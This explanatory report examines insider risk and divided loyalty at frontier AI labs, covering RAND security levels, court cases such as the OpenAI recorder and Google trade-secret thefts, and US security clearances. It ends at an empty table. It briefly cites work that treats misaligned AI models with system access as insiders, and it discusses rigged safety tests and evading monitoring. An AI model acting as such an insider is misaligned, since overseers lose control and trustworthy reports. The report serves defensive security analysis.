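# Divided loyalties and insider risk at frontier AI companies

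## What insider risk and divided loyalty mean at an AI company

Insider risk is the chance that a person with authorised access to an organisation causes harm through that access, on purpose or not. Banks, hospitals and armies have long dealt with it, but it is newer to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some employees can copy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Others learn the company's plans or help decide whether a model is safe to release. Some of these people also owe loyalty to a family, a country, a former employer or a cause, and may have to choose between that loyalty and their job.

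### Insiders, ties and acts

An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or decisions, whether or not they have done anything wrong. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, includes contractors, vendors and repair staff with a badge, as well as people who no longer have access but still know how the organisation works. At an AI lab, insiders include research scientists, board members, outside testers with a login, and former engineers who remember the settings of the last training run.

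Until 2023, NPSA, the UK's authority on personnel security, defined an insider as a person who exploits legitimate access or intends to. It changed the definition because people were using the word both for the whole workforce and for the few members who do harm. NPSA now defines an insider as anyone with access or inside knowledge, and insider risk as the likelihood and impact of harm from what such people do or fail to do. An insider threat is a person or group who intends harm or is likely to cause it, and an insider event is the activity itself. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) still defines an insider as a person who betrays trust. The neutral meaning is more useful in an argument about loyalty, because under the narrow one, calling an employee an insider accuses her of betrayal.

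Harm counts whether or not anyone meant it. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, go through the American definitions and find that they cover carelessness, mistakes, and acts that the person believes to be righteous. (Their own argument is that AI models with access to sensitive systems are insiders too. Background checks and clearances, though, are tools for judging people.)

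Divided loyalty is an allegiance to a relative, state, institution or cause that can conflict with the duties of the job. A tie, a conflict and an act are easy to confuse. An engineer whose mother lives abroad has a tie, which may never matter. If an official visits the mother, asks about her daughter's work and mentions how helpful it would be to see a certain document, the engineer then has a conflict. She did nothing to cause it, and she may report it to the security team that same afternoon. There is an act only if she copies the document.

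In NPSA's terms, the copying is the insider event. The tie isn't part of any of the four definitions, except perhaps through the word "likely", and much of the dispute over vetting is about how likely a tie makes a person to do anything. An employer can learn of a tie by asking at the interview. It learns of a conflict mostly when the employee comes forward, which she is unlikely to do if she expects to lose her job over the tie alone. It learns of acts from logs, if at all. Martin and Mercer note that most known insiders turned harmful after they joined, so ties are often all an employer can find at the hiring stage.

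### Family, country and institution

Family loyalty matters mainly because outsiders can exploit it. For example, police in an engineer's home country might arrest his brother over an unpaid tax bill. The engineer maintains the servers on which a lab trains its models, and a stranger writes to say that the matter could go away if he describes how the lab stores its weights. He could face this pressure even if he detests that government and emigrated to get away from it. RAND (2024), an American research institute, lists extortion, bribery and the planting of job candidates among the ways to steal a model.

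People can act on national loyalty without anyone pressuring them. For example, a researcher who thinks it dangerous for a few foreign companies to own the best AI might send her notes on a training method to an old professor who now works for her government. Citizenship is a poor guide to who holds such convictions, because a colleague born in the same town may think the opposite, and the country people serve may not be the one they come from. An employee who secretly gives company plans to the lab's own government because he thinks it ought to know is also acting on national loyalty.

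Institutional loyalty is loyalty to a company, a university, a funder or a movement. Suppose an evaluator who tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon came from a campaign group that wants such models banned, and most of his friends are still there. He scores a borderline result as dangerous, where a colleague with a large holding of company shares would have scored it as safe. Neither has stolen anything or would call this disloyalty. In its mild form, institutional loyalty is probably the most common kind of divided loyalty at a lab, given how much of their own company staff can own. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, relays reports that about 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in a single sale the previous October.

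Much insider risk has nothing to do with loyalty. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on tampering with models, lists people with a personal grievance alongside ideologues and recruits of foreign intelligence services, and CISA describes employees who want to "get even" over a promotion or a bonus. But Martin and Mercer judge that insiders could do the most damage when a capable outside power, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them. This partly explains why ties to foreign states dominate the debate.

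### What an insider can harm

A lab's most valuable possession is usually its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever has a copy can run the model and alter it. RAND singled out the weights because the data, computing power and researchers' improvements that make a model expensive all go into them. It cites a figure of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training), which it may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments.

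A lab cannot recall a stolen copy of a model. When a customer misuses a model through the lab's website, the lab can close the account, because every request passes through its own servers. A stolen copy runs on somebody else's machines, so the lab cannot see what the new owner does with it, switch it off or count any further copies. Even if police recover a hard drive, they may never learn whether it held the only copy. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that the new owner can also train away the safety measures. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes the same loss of control when a developer publishes weights on purpose. Theft could be worse than publication. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), closed models are on average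 more capable than open ones, and stolen weights might come with none of the usual mitigations. A copy becomes outdated as labs train better models, but this limits the commercial loss more than the danger, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software keeps that skill.

Code and training methods are smaller than model weights and harder to guard. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, so a lab has some chance of noticing if someone moves them. RAND observes that the model's architecture could leave "in the mind of an engineer", and far more people need to know it. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on protecting labs from states, said that a key algorithmic secret may be a couple of lines of code. An insider can also damage this material without taking it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions an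 intern who allegedly sabotaged a training run by altering code, though the story comes from a Chinese news source via Reuters and has few details.

Confidential plans include release dates, known security holes and sometimes the existence of a model. By Delaney and colleagues' count, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities in attacking software, for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Anyone who worked with it in that time knew something that rival companies and foreign governments would have paid to learn. Some of the information became public in March because a content system was wrongly configured. If an employee or contractor made that mistake, the leak would count as an insider event even though it involved no disloyalty.

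Safety decisions are the least tangible of these targets. Before releasing a model, staff test it for dangerous abilities, compare the results with risk thresholds (the levels at which the lab has promised stronger safeguards), and recommend for or against release. An insider could make a test too easy, argue for a looser threshold, leave a worrying result out of a summary, or delay a release by feigning doubts. None of this requires taking files, and each step may look like a judgement an honest colleague could have made. Delaney and colleagues warn that sabotage of safety research could compound over time and be hard to detect.

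### Why safety and security teams are a special case

To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, a tester needs a version that will answer the question. Labs therefore keep "helpful-only" models, which lack the training and filters that make the public version refuse. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists others: models trained to deceive or cheat so that researchers can study the behaviour, and models tuned to be as dangerous as possible to show how much harm they could do. People who work on safety have the best reason to use these models, which are also more useful to a thief than the public product because their safeguards have already been removed.

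Security staff read the monitoring records, so they know which actions set off an alarm. Delaney and colleagues advise labs to report their insider defences to regulators in a confidential annex, because a published account might show a malicious insider how to evade them. Security staff already know how those defences work. They also investigate colleagues. A disloyal investigator could clear a friend, learn that an inquiry was closing in, or tell a foreign service which employees have debts or frightened relatives, helping it choose whom to approach next.

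Company leaders also rely on what insiders tell them. A chief executive who approves a release has probably not rerun the tests; she has read a summary by people whose job is to know the results. If the summary is biased, it will bias her decision, and the team that made the error is the one that would normally catch it.

None of this suggests that safety and security staff are less loyal than anyone else, and other people also have unusual power. *AI Integrity* expresses at least as much concern about executives, who can often override security controls, and about junior engineers, who handle training data and weights every day and attract little notice.

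### RAND's Security Levels and where the labs stand

RAND's report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, provides the scale the field commonly uses to rate how well a lab protects its model weights. RAND defines each Security Level, from SL1 to SL5, by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
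| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Arguably, most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

SL2 does not address insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level. SL3 is the first level meant to stop them, largely by reducing the number of people who can access the weights and limiting what those people can do. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible".

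The scale sorts attackers by their resources, so an angry employee acting alone belongs at SL3. The engineer with the arrested brother is better thought of as part of an SL4 or SL5 operation, because he has an intelligence service's money, tools and patience behind him. Anthropic acknowledged in a February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, that "sophisticated insiders" were beyond the security standard it then applied. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda based on interviews with industry and government experts, say that threats from states exceed what any single company can handle.

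In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some far behind. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* called the labs "broadly equivalent" to SL3. The most recent estimate comes from a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, says only "below".

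These estimates come from outsiders and unnamed sources, and they use a scale that RAND itself said was not a compliance regime. They roughly agree, but the small gap between "at" and "just below" SL3 matters more for insider risk than headlines about hackers suggest. SL3 is the first level that deals with employees, so a lab just below it has not finished putting in place the protections that should stop an employee acting alone.

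People who take insider risk seriously disagree about the remedy. Some want governments to clear lab staff much as they clear people who handle state secrets. This position fits the premise of *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) that Washington should take responsibility for the labs' security rather than leave it to business. Others would vet each person's history, ties and exposure to pressure without excluding any nationality. Thiergart, for example, proposes keeping anyone who wants to be on the American side and can pass some new kind of check. A third group doubts that anyone can judge loyalty well enough, and would limit what any employee, trusted or not, can do alone.

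## Insider cases at AI and technology companies

On 30 September 2026, staff at OpenAI found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that its executives use. Nine days later, the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers. His case involves a foreign government, a job offer and a family returning home. Prosecutors have not charged him with spying, and a judge has questioned whether they have the evidence to do so. Older cases at Google and Twitter that have gone through the courts help in judging how much to infer from this one.

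### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Before that he worked at Meta. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer said after the arrest that he "came to the US with a dream" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*). His job gave him access to OpenAI's San Francisco offices but did not entitle him to enter the conference room at issue or attend meetings there.

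Someone had wrapped the recorder in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI worked out that it had been in place since about 28 September. The room had no camera at the time, but ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes footage from elsewhere in the building showing Alfozan near the room half a dozen times that month. The company then installed a camera, which filmed him entering and checking behind the television. OpenAI says it also used its own AI models to understand the device and trace it to him.

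The criminal complaint contains other circumstantial evidence. Alfozan had repeatedly used a productivity tool to look up the company's building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. Before his arrest, he left a bag unattended in another room with his wallet, identification and a second recorder inside. Investigators also say he used his wife's account with an AI chatbot to research how to build a recorder that ran continuously, started when people spoke and encrypted its recordings. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes some of these queries, including one about "live listening".

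OpenAI said on 13 October that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. This is reassuring about the most valuable files, but it doesn't cover conversations in the room, where executives discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government, and sometimes briefed officials.

Prosecutors brought a single charge, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They do not have to show whom the recordings were for to prove it. Officials nonetheless presented the arrest as a national security matter from the first day. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats".

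### The Saudi contacts

Most of the evidence for a foreign connection comes from a memo that prosecutors filed on 18 October to keep Alfozan in jail. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), the memo alleges that he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, the last on 5 October. The royal allegedly told him about a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and repeatedly tried to recruit him. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did, and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors take as agreement. Asked when he would leave OpenAI, he said he would wait until his stock vested.

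Alfozan also had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, at the start of his parental leave. Investigators found a note headed "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September, that included an apartment, a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his son. After the arrest, his wife and son left without him on a flight that a Saudi military official allegedly booked and paid for. Reports differ on who booked the original tickets. ABC News reported that Alfozan booked his own, while the Jerusalem Post reported a claim that the Saudi government booked the family's flights.

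Much of this would look the same if he were simply moving home for a better job. People who plan to emigrate look for apartments, and an OpenAI engineer would be an obvious recruit for a new national AI programme. In the messages that ABC News quotes, nobody asks him to record anything. The recorder is harder to explain innocently, but it doesn't by itself show who wanted the recordings. In a passage quoted by Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), prosecutors wrote that he might have meant to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, "or both".

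The Saudi government's help to Alfozan's family is also ambiguous, because a state might do the same for an agent or for a well-connected citizen arrested abroad. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles went further and offered to cover his entire bond. At the hearing on 19 October, magistrate judge Alex Tse asked whether the offer would stand even if the bond were $10 million, and said it looked like "a blank check". He ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk. If a foreign state will pay any sum, a bond gives the defendant no financial reason to stay, whether or not he ever worked for that state.

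### The release on bond

By November prosecutors had searched Alfozan's personal computer and reported finding hundreds of audio files. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, prosecutors said the files included dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", many touching on possible trade secrets. If that is right, the recording began weeks before 28 September, when the device that OpenAI found was installed. OpenAI found that device within two days but would have missed the earlier recording.

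His lawyer, David Rizk, asked for his release. In its motion, the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Both this and the account of the audio files could be true. A recording can contain a trade secret without showing that the person who made it meant to use the secret or pass it on, and finding no "new" evidence doesn't rule out evidence prosecutors already had in October. Prosecutors replied that the defence had presumed, "without support", that their investigation was over.

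Tse granted the release on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, adding that the government did not have one. Alfozan was to put up half of the $1 million bail and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), so the money no longer depended on the consulate. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California, and 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026) says he will await trial at his home in Millbrae. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

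A bail hearing decides whether a defendant is likely to return to court, so the ruling has little to do with whether he planted the recorder. Tse was judging whether the suspicion of spying justified jailing him before trial on a charge that doesn't include spying. Prosecutors have warned that they could still add charges. But nearly two months after the discovery, and with access to his messages and computer, they had not shown the judge that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked for the recordings.

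CNBC also described Alfozan as a venture partner in a Saudi venture capital firm that lists a prince among its partners. CNBC did not report any accusation against the prince. Depending on when the role began, an employer might have learned of it by asking about outside positions. Such a role is a more specific warning sign than nationality because it gives a person a business reason to want OpenAI's plans, though many engineers advise investors and do nothing wrong.

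### Linwei Ding at Google

The case of Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, has gone much further through the courts. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. His job gave him access to information about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said some of the material concerned chips that Google designs to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. The case concerned designs for the machines that train models and did not involve model weights.

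Between May 2022 and April 2023, a Google employee uploaded more than two thousand pages to his personal Google Cloud account, according to trial evidence summarised in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). According to his March 2024 indictment, he avoided immediate detection by copying text from Google's files into the notes application on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those.

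During the same period, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own AI company in Shanghai. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Although Ding's methods took little skill, no one questioned him until more than seven months after the main theft had ended, and Google caught him partly by luck. According to the indictment, the company noticed further uploads in December 2023, while he was in China. Ding told an investigator that he had saved the files as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Google learned only after he resigned a few weeks later that he had presented himself at an investor event in Beijing as the chief executive of another company. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge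 at the door to make it look as if he was at work in the US.

In January 2026, after an eleven-day trial, a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The two crimes can involve the same documents, but for espionage, prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In Ding's case, they pointed to investor presentations in which he cited China's policy of promoting AI, and to his application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, in which he wrote of helping China build computing power at an international level.

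On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts and upheld the other seven. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. His ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A founder who praises national policy in a pitch or applies for a public grant may be sincere, or may be telling investors and officials what they like to hear. The jury had concluded that Ding was sincere, but the judge held that the evidence could not support that conclusion.

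The court had scheduled sentencing for 1 September, with a maximum of ten years on each remaining count. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding was appealing the conviction by October. That month the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, including his own company and a Beijing investment firm that runs programmes for start-ups. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) describes the theft as apparently meant to benefit Chinese firms, which is consistent with the remaining counts. Two months after the ruling, China Money Network still described him as convicted of economic espionage. The case now belongs under theft for private gain rather than among proven cases of AI espionage for China.

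### Three engineers and Iran

In February 2026 a federal grand jury in California indicted three engineers, two sisters and the husband of one of them, over secrets from Google and other technology companies. Both sisters had worked at Google before moving to another company, and the husband worked at a third. According to the indictment, they passed files to one another's work devices and to personal accounts, and some of the material ended up in Iran. The material was chip technology related to processor security and cryptography, and had little to do with AI models.

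Google's internal monitoring flagged one of the sisters in 2023, and the company cut off her access. She signed a statement denying that she had shared confidential information. Prosecutors allege that she and her husband then began photographing computer screens, and that she photographed his work screen the night before they travelled to Iran. Photographing a screen leaves no record of a file transfer, so better download logging would not have caught it.

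The indictment, which is only an accusation, charged them with stealing trade secrets and obstructing justice, but not with economic espionage. The destination alone does not show that they were working for Tehran, since people also take their work with them when they visit relatives. If the allegations are right, the most important family tie was between three people with jobs in Silicon Valley, and a check for relatives who might be threatened abroad would have missed it.

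### Saudi recruits at Twitter

The clearest case of a state recruiting a technology company's staff predates the current AI boom. In 2014 and 2015 an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince, cultivated two Twitter employees. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, managed the company's relations with prominent users in the Middle East. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, was an engineer who helped keep the site running. Both could look up users' personal details, though neither needed them for his job.

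Abouammo received a luxury watch and at least $200,000 in payments. Prosecutors said that in return he looked up the email addresses and phone numbers behind accounts critical of the Saudi government. His lawyers argued that he had only been doing his job and that the real culprit had escaped. In August 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other crimes, and a judge later sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2024 but ordered a new sentencing. A year later the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether prosecutors had brought the charge of falsifying a record in the right district.

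Alzabarah's access did more damage. The complaint against him alleges that he viewed the data of more than 6,000 accounts over about six months in 2015. Investigators found notes suggesting that he hoped for a permanent job in return. When Twitter's managers confronted him that December, he said he had viewed the data out of curiosity. They put him on leave, and the next day he flew to Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter. US prosecutors charged him in 2019, but he has never stood trial.

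A rule based on citizenship would have flagged one of the two men in the Twitter case and missed the one a jury convicted. The money, the watch and the contact with the official were better clues than either man's citizenship. They also make that case stronger than the current one against Alfozan. In the Twitter case, prosecutors could match payments from a state's representative with searches that served that state. In the OpenAI case, they have described messages and travel help, but they have not shown a request for information or a payment in return for it.

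### Thefts and sabotage with no foreign tie

AI companies have accused employees hired by rivals of taking confidential information. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, after selling about $7 million of company stock and accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI then sued OpenAI, alleging a wider effort to obtain its secrets by hiring its staff.

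Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI on 15 June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had already rewritten its complaint once and that the judge did not let it try again. The ruling concerns what OpenAI knew and did and leaves open whether Li took anything, just as the ruling on Ding's espionage counts did not overturn the theft counts.

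Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, brought a similar suit against its competitor Mercor in September 2025. It accused a former employee of taking more than a hundred confidential documents with him. A founder of Mercor said the company had not used them. Suits like these are hard to weigh as evidence, because even a company that loses can gain by slowing a rival's hiring and warning its own remaining staff. But the underlying temptation is plausible, even with no foreign government involved. An engineer who changes jobs has a reason to bring useful material along, and the new employer benefits whether or not it asked for the material.

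ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said that an intern tampered with code in June and July 2024 to disrupt his own team's training runs, because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its computing resources. It dismissed him that August and later sued him in Beijing for eight million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to ByteDance, he has repeatedly denied the sabotage. The company also rejected rumours of far larger losses and said its commercial models were unaffected.

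The details deserve some caution because the company is both the accuser and the main source. The episode is still useful for thinking about access, because an intern had enough of it to spoil expensive work over several weeks. His alleged grievance was about a shared cluster of chips, so checking his foreign relatives or finances before he started probably would not have predicted what happened.

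### Weights and safety decisions

In these cases, people took, or allegedly took, conversations, designs, documents and user data. None of the cases shows an insider passing a frontier lab's closed weights to a foreign state or altering a safety decision on a state's behalf.

Model weights have leaked, though there is no sign that a foreign state was involved. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of LLaMA, its first widely used language model, with researchers who applied for access. Within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 a model from Mistral, a French developer, appeared online without permission. Mistral's chief executive blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. That employee was an insider under the broad definition, though Mistral had probably never had a chance to vet them. Both leaks came from sharing a model outside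 the company, and neither involved the most capable model of its day.

The absence of a known theft on behalf of a state is only weak evidence that none has happened. Most of the cases above became public because prosecutors or a company went to court, but companies can often deal with problems quietly. A rigged safety test is also harder to recognise as wrongdoing than a recorder behind a television, because it could be an honest mistake. Even if it was deliberate, it isn't obvious what crime a prosecutor would charge. Court cases are therefore better evidence about the theft of files than about the corruption of safety work.

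The table separates what the accusers say about motive from what they have proved.

| Person and company | Motive | Object | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Business prospects, help to a foreign government, or both, according to prosecutors | Executives' conversations | One interception charge; he pleads not guilty; jury selection due January 2027 |
| Ding, Google | His own start-up and a post at another | Designs for AI data centres and chips | Convicted of stealing trade secrets; judge threw out the espionage counts; on appeal |
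| Three relatives, Google and other companies | Not established | Processor security and cryptography | Indicted in February 2026; no espionage charge in that indictment |
| Abouammo, Twitter | Money and gifts from a Saudi official | Personal details of government critics | Convicted in 2022; appeals court upheld the convictions in 2024 |
| Alzabarah, Twitter | Hope of a permanent job, according to the complaint | Data from more than 6,000 accounts | Charged in 2019; never tried |
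| Li, xAI | A job at a rival, according to xAI | Confidential files about Grok | Civil allegations; judge dismissed the related suit against OpenAI |
| Intern, ByteDance | Anger over computing resources, according to ByteDance | His team's training runs | Company's account and civil suit; he denies it |
| Customer's employee, Mistral | Enthusiasm, according to Mistral | Weights of an older model | Chief executive's public statement |

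## The case for government security clearances at AI companies

Google learned only after Linwei Ding resigned that he had been presenting himself as the head of another company. An employer can check a candidate's criminal record and call former managers, but it has few ways to find out whom the candidate meets abroad or who has offered them a job there. Governments have more ways to find this out, and they already use them to vet people who handle state secrets. A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information. Some people who fear theft from frontier labs want the US government to make a similar decision about anyone who can access the model weights.

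### Why a government should do the checking

A lab whose model weights are stolen loses part of its lead over competitors. If a hostile state then uses the model to break into hospitals and power companies, most of the victims will be people who never dealt with the lab. A company that spends on security only what its own losses justify will therefore spend too little. Gekker and colleagues argue along these lines for public investment in protections that companies "cannot justify commercially". This argument alone doesn't establish a need for clearances, because it supports almost any public help with security, including paying for more secure storage.

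The case for checking people depends more on how states recruit. A Saudi official cultivated Twitter employees over months, while a lab may interview a candidate for only a few hours. Gekker and colleagues cite North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get American IT jobs. They also say Ding stole secrets for China's benefit, but they wrote before the judge threw out the espionage counts. The North Korean example is stronger, although it shows companies failing to verify identity, which is easier than working out whom someone might serve.

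The government's main advantage is information. An intelligence service may know that a consultant offering a researcher paid advisory work reports to a foreign ministry. A commercial background check won't reveal that, and the researcher may not know it.

State law can also hinder private checks. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an employer there that orders an outside investigator's report on a candidate must describe the inquiry to her, get her written consent and let her request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". Government officials could keep the assessment and give the lab only a recommendation, but the candidate then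 couldn't correct any mistakes in it.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of protections against the most capable states, includes private vetting but concedes that labs may still need the government's involvement. It sorts staff into five tiers and requires interviews with employees in the top two and with their referees. It describes this as the closest a private company can feasibly come to a clearance programme.

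### How a clearance works

A person can get a security clearance only if a federal agency needs them to see classified material and sponsors them, either as its own employee or as a contractor's. A company also needs a facility clearance before it can take on classified work. A lab that does no classified work therefore has no ordinary way to get its staff cleared, however valuable its model weights are.

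The candidate fills in the SF-86, a questionnaire of more than a hundred pages about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators take her fingerprints, search records and, for higher clearances, interview her and people who know her. Some agencies add a polygraph. Lying on the form can be a crime, and officials may deny her a clearance for hiding a fact that would have been harmless if she had disclosed it.

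In the next step, adjudication, officials weigh the investigators' findings against the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD 4, which the director of national intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent. The thirteen guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers. The Department of Energy, which grants its own clearances for nuclear work, adopted the same standard.

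Officials deciding whether to grant a clearance must consider the "whole person", including how long ago something happened, why the candidate did it and whether it is likely to happen again. RAND's guide to the process explains that no single issue is automatically disqualifying, though Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4) allows officials to deny a clearance over one issue. Any doubt counts against the candidate. On loyalty, SEAD 4 states, "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators."

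If the Defense Department declines to clear a contractor's employee, it sends him a statement of reasons. He can reply and have a hearing before an administrative judge, and either side can appeal. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 25-00962* (2026), an engineer filed his questionnaire in May 2024, received a statement of reasons in October 2025, had his hearing in April 2026 and was refused a clearance that June.

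Checks continue after an employee receives a clearance. Under continuous vetting, automated systems search criminal, financial and other records for as long as she holds a trusted job, and she must report certain foreign contacts and travel. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, warns that such systems may flag harmless behaviour as a concern and leave the employee to dispute it. When a real concern comes up, adjudicators consider whether she reported it voluntarily and answered questions truthfully. That gives an employee who comes under pressure some reason to come forward, although officials may suspend her access while they decide.

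### Foreign influence and foreign preference

Guideline B, on foreign influence, deals with divided loyalty most directly. Officials look for foreign contacts or interests that could split a person's allegiance or give someone a way to pressure or manipulate her. The contact may be a relative, a friend, a business partner or a housemate of any citizenship. Officials also consider property and investments abroad, contacts she failed to report, dealings with foreign intelligence staff, and signs that a foreign country's representatives are trying to make her more vulnerable. They take into account which country is involved, especially if it is known for targeting Americans to get protected information.

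A relative abroad raises a concern only if the contact creates a "heightened risk". In the engineer's case, the government's lawyer described this as any risk above the normal one of knowing someone who lives under a foreign government, and "not a high standard to meet". The candidate then has to show that one or more of these conditions settles the concern:

- The relationship, the country and what the relatives do there make it unlikely that she will have to choose between them and the United States.
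- Her sense of obligation abroad is so slight, or her American ties are so deep and long-standing, that officials can expect her to choose the United States.
- Her contact is so casual and infrequent that it creates little risk.
- The contact was on US government business, or the agency approved it.
- She promptly reported contacts, requests and threats as the rules require.
- Her foreign money or property is too small or routine to give anyone leverage.

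Under Guideline C, on foreign preference, officials ask whether the person herself has acted as if she preferred another country to the United States. Warning signs include acquiring another citizenship, concealing a foreign passport, using one to leave the US, and seeking a post in a foreign government or army. Dual citizenship does not disqualify her unless it conflicts with US interests or she tries to hide it. Officials can set the concern aside if she has the other citizenship only by birth or parentage, is willing to give it up, or used its rights before she became an American, or if the country poses little risk.

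The engineer's case shows that the two guidelines can lead to different findings about the same person. Born in Uzbekistan, he served in the Israeli military from 1995 to 2006 and became a US citizen in 2020. The judge decided that he had answered the concerns about foreign preference, including his military service. But the judge still refused him a clearance because his parents lived in Israel, his wife's parents lived in Russia, and the family spoke to them most weeks.

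SEAD 4 prohibits discrimination by national origin, but earlier rules were stricter about foreign ties. Until 2008, everyone in a person's immediate family normally had to be a US citizen for that person to get access to classified intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Directive Eases Clearance Restrictions on Foreign Ties* (2008). The rule had kept out linguists and regional experts whom the agencies wanted to hire.

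### An invented case: a safety researcher with parents in China

Suppose a researcher called Zhao came from Chengdu to California for her doctorate in 2012 and became a US citizen in 2023. She tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks at a frontier lab, and she needs access to the weights of a version without safeguards. The lab has won a classified contract for this work, and an agency sponsors her for a clearance. Her SF-86 is complete and honest.

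| Fact | For clearance | Against clearance |
|---|---|---|
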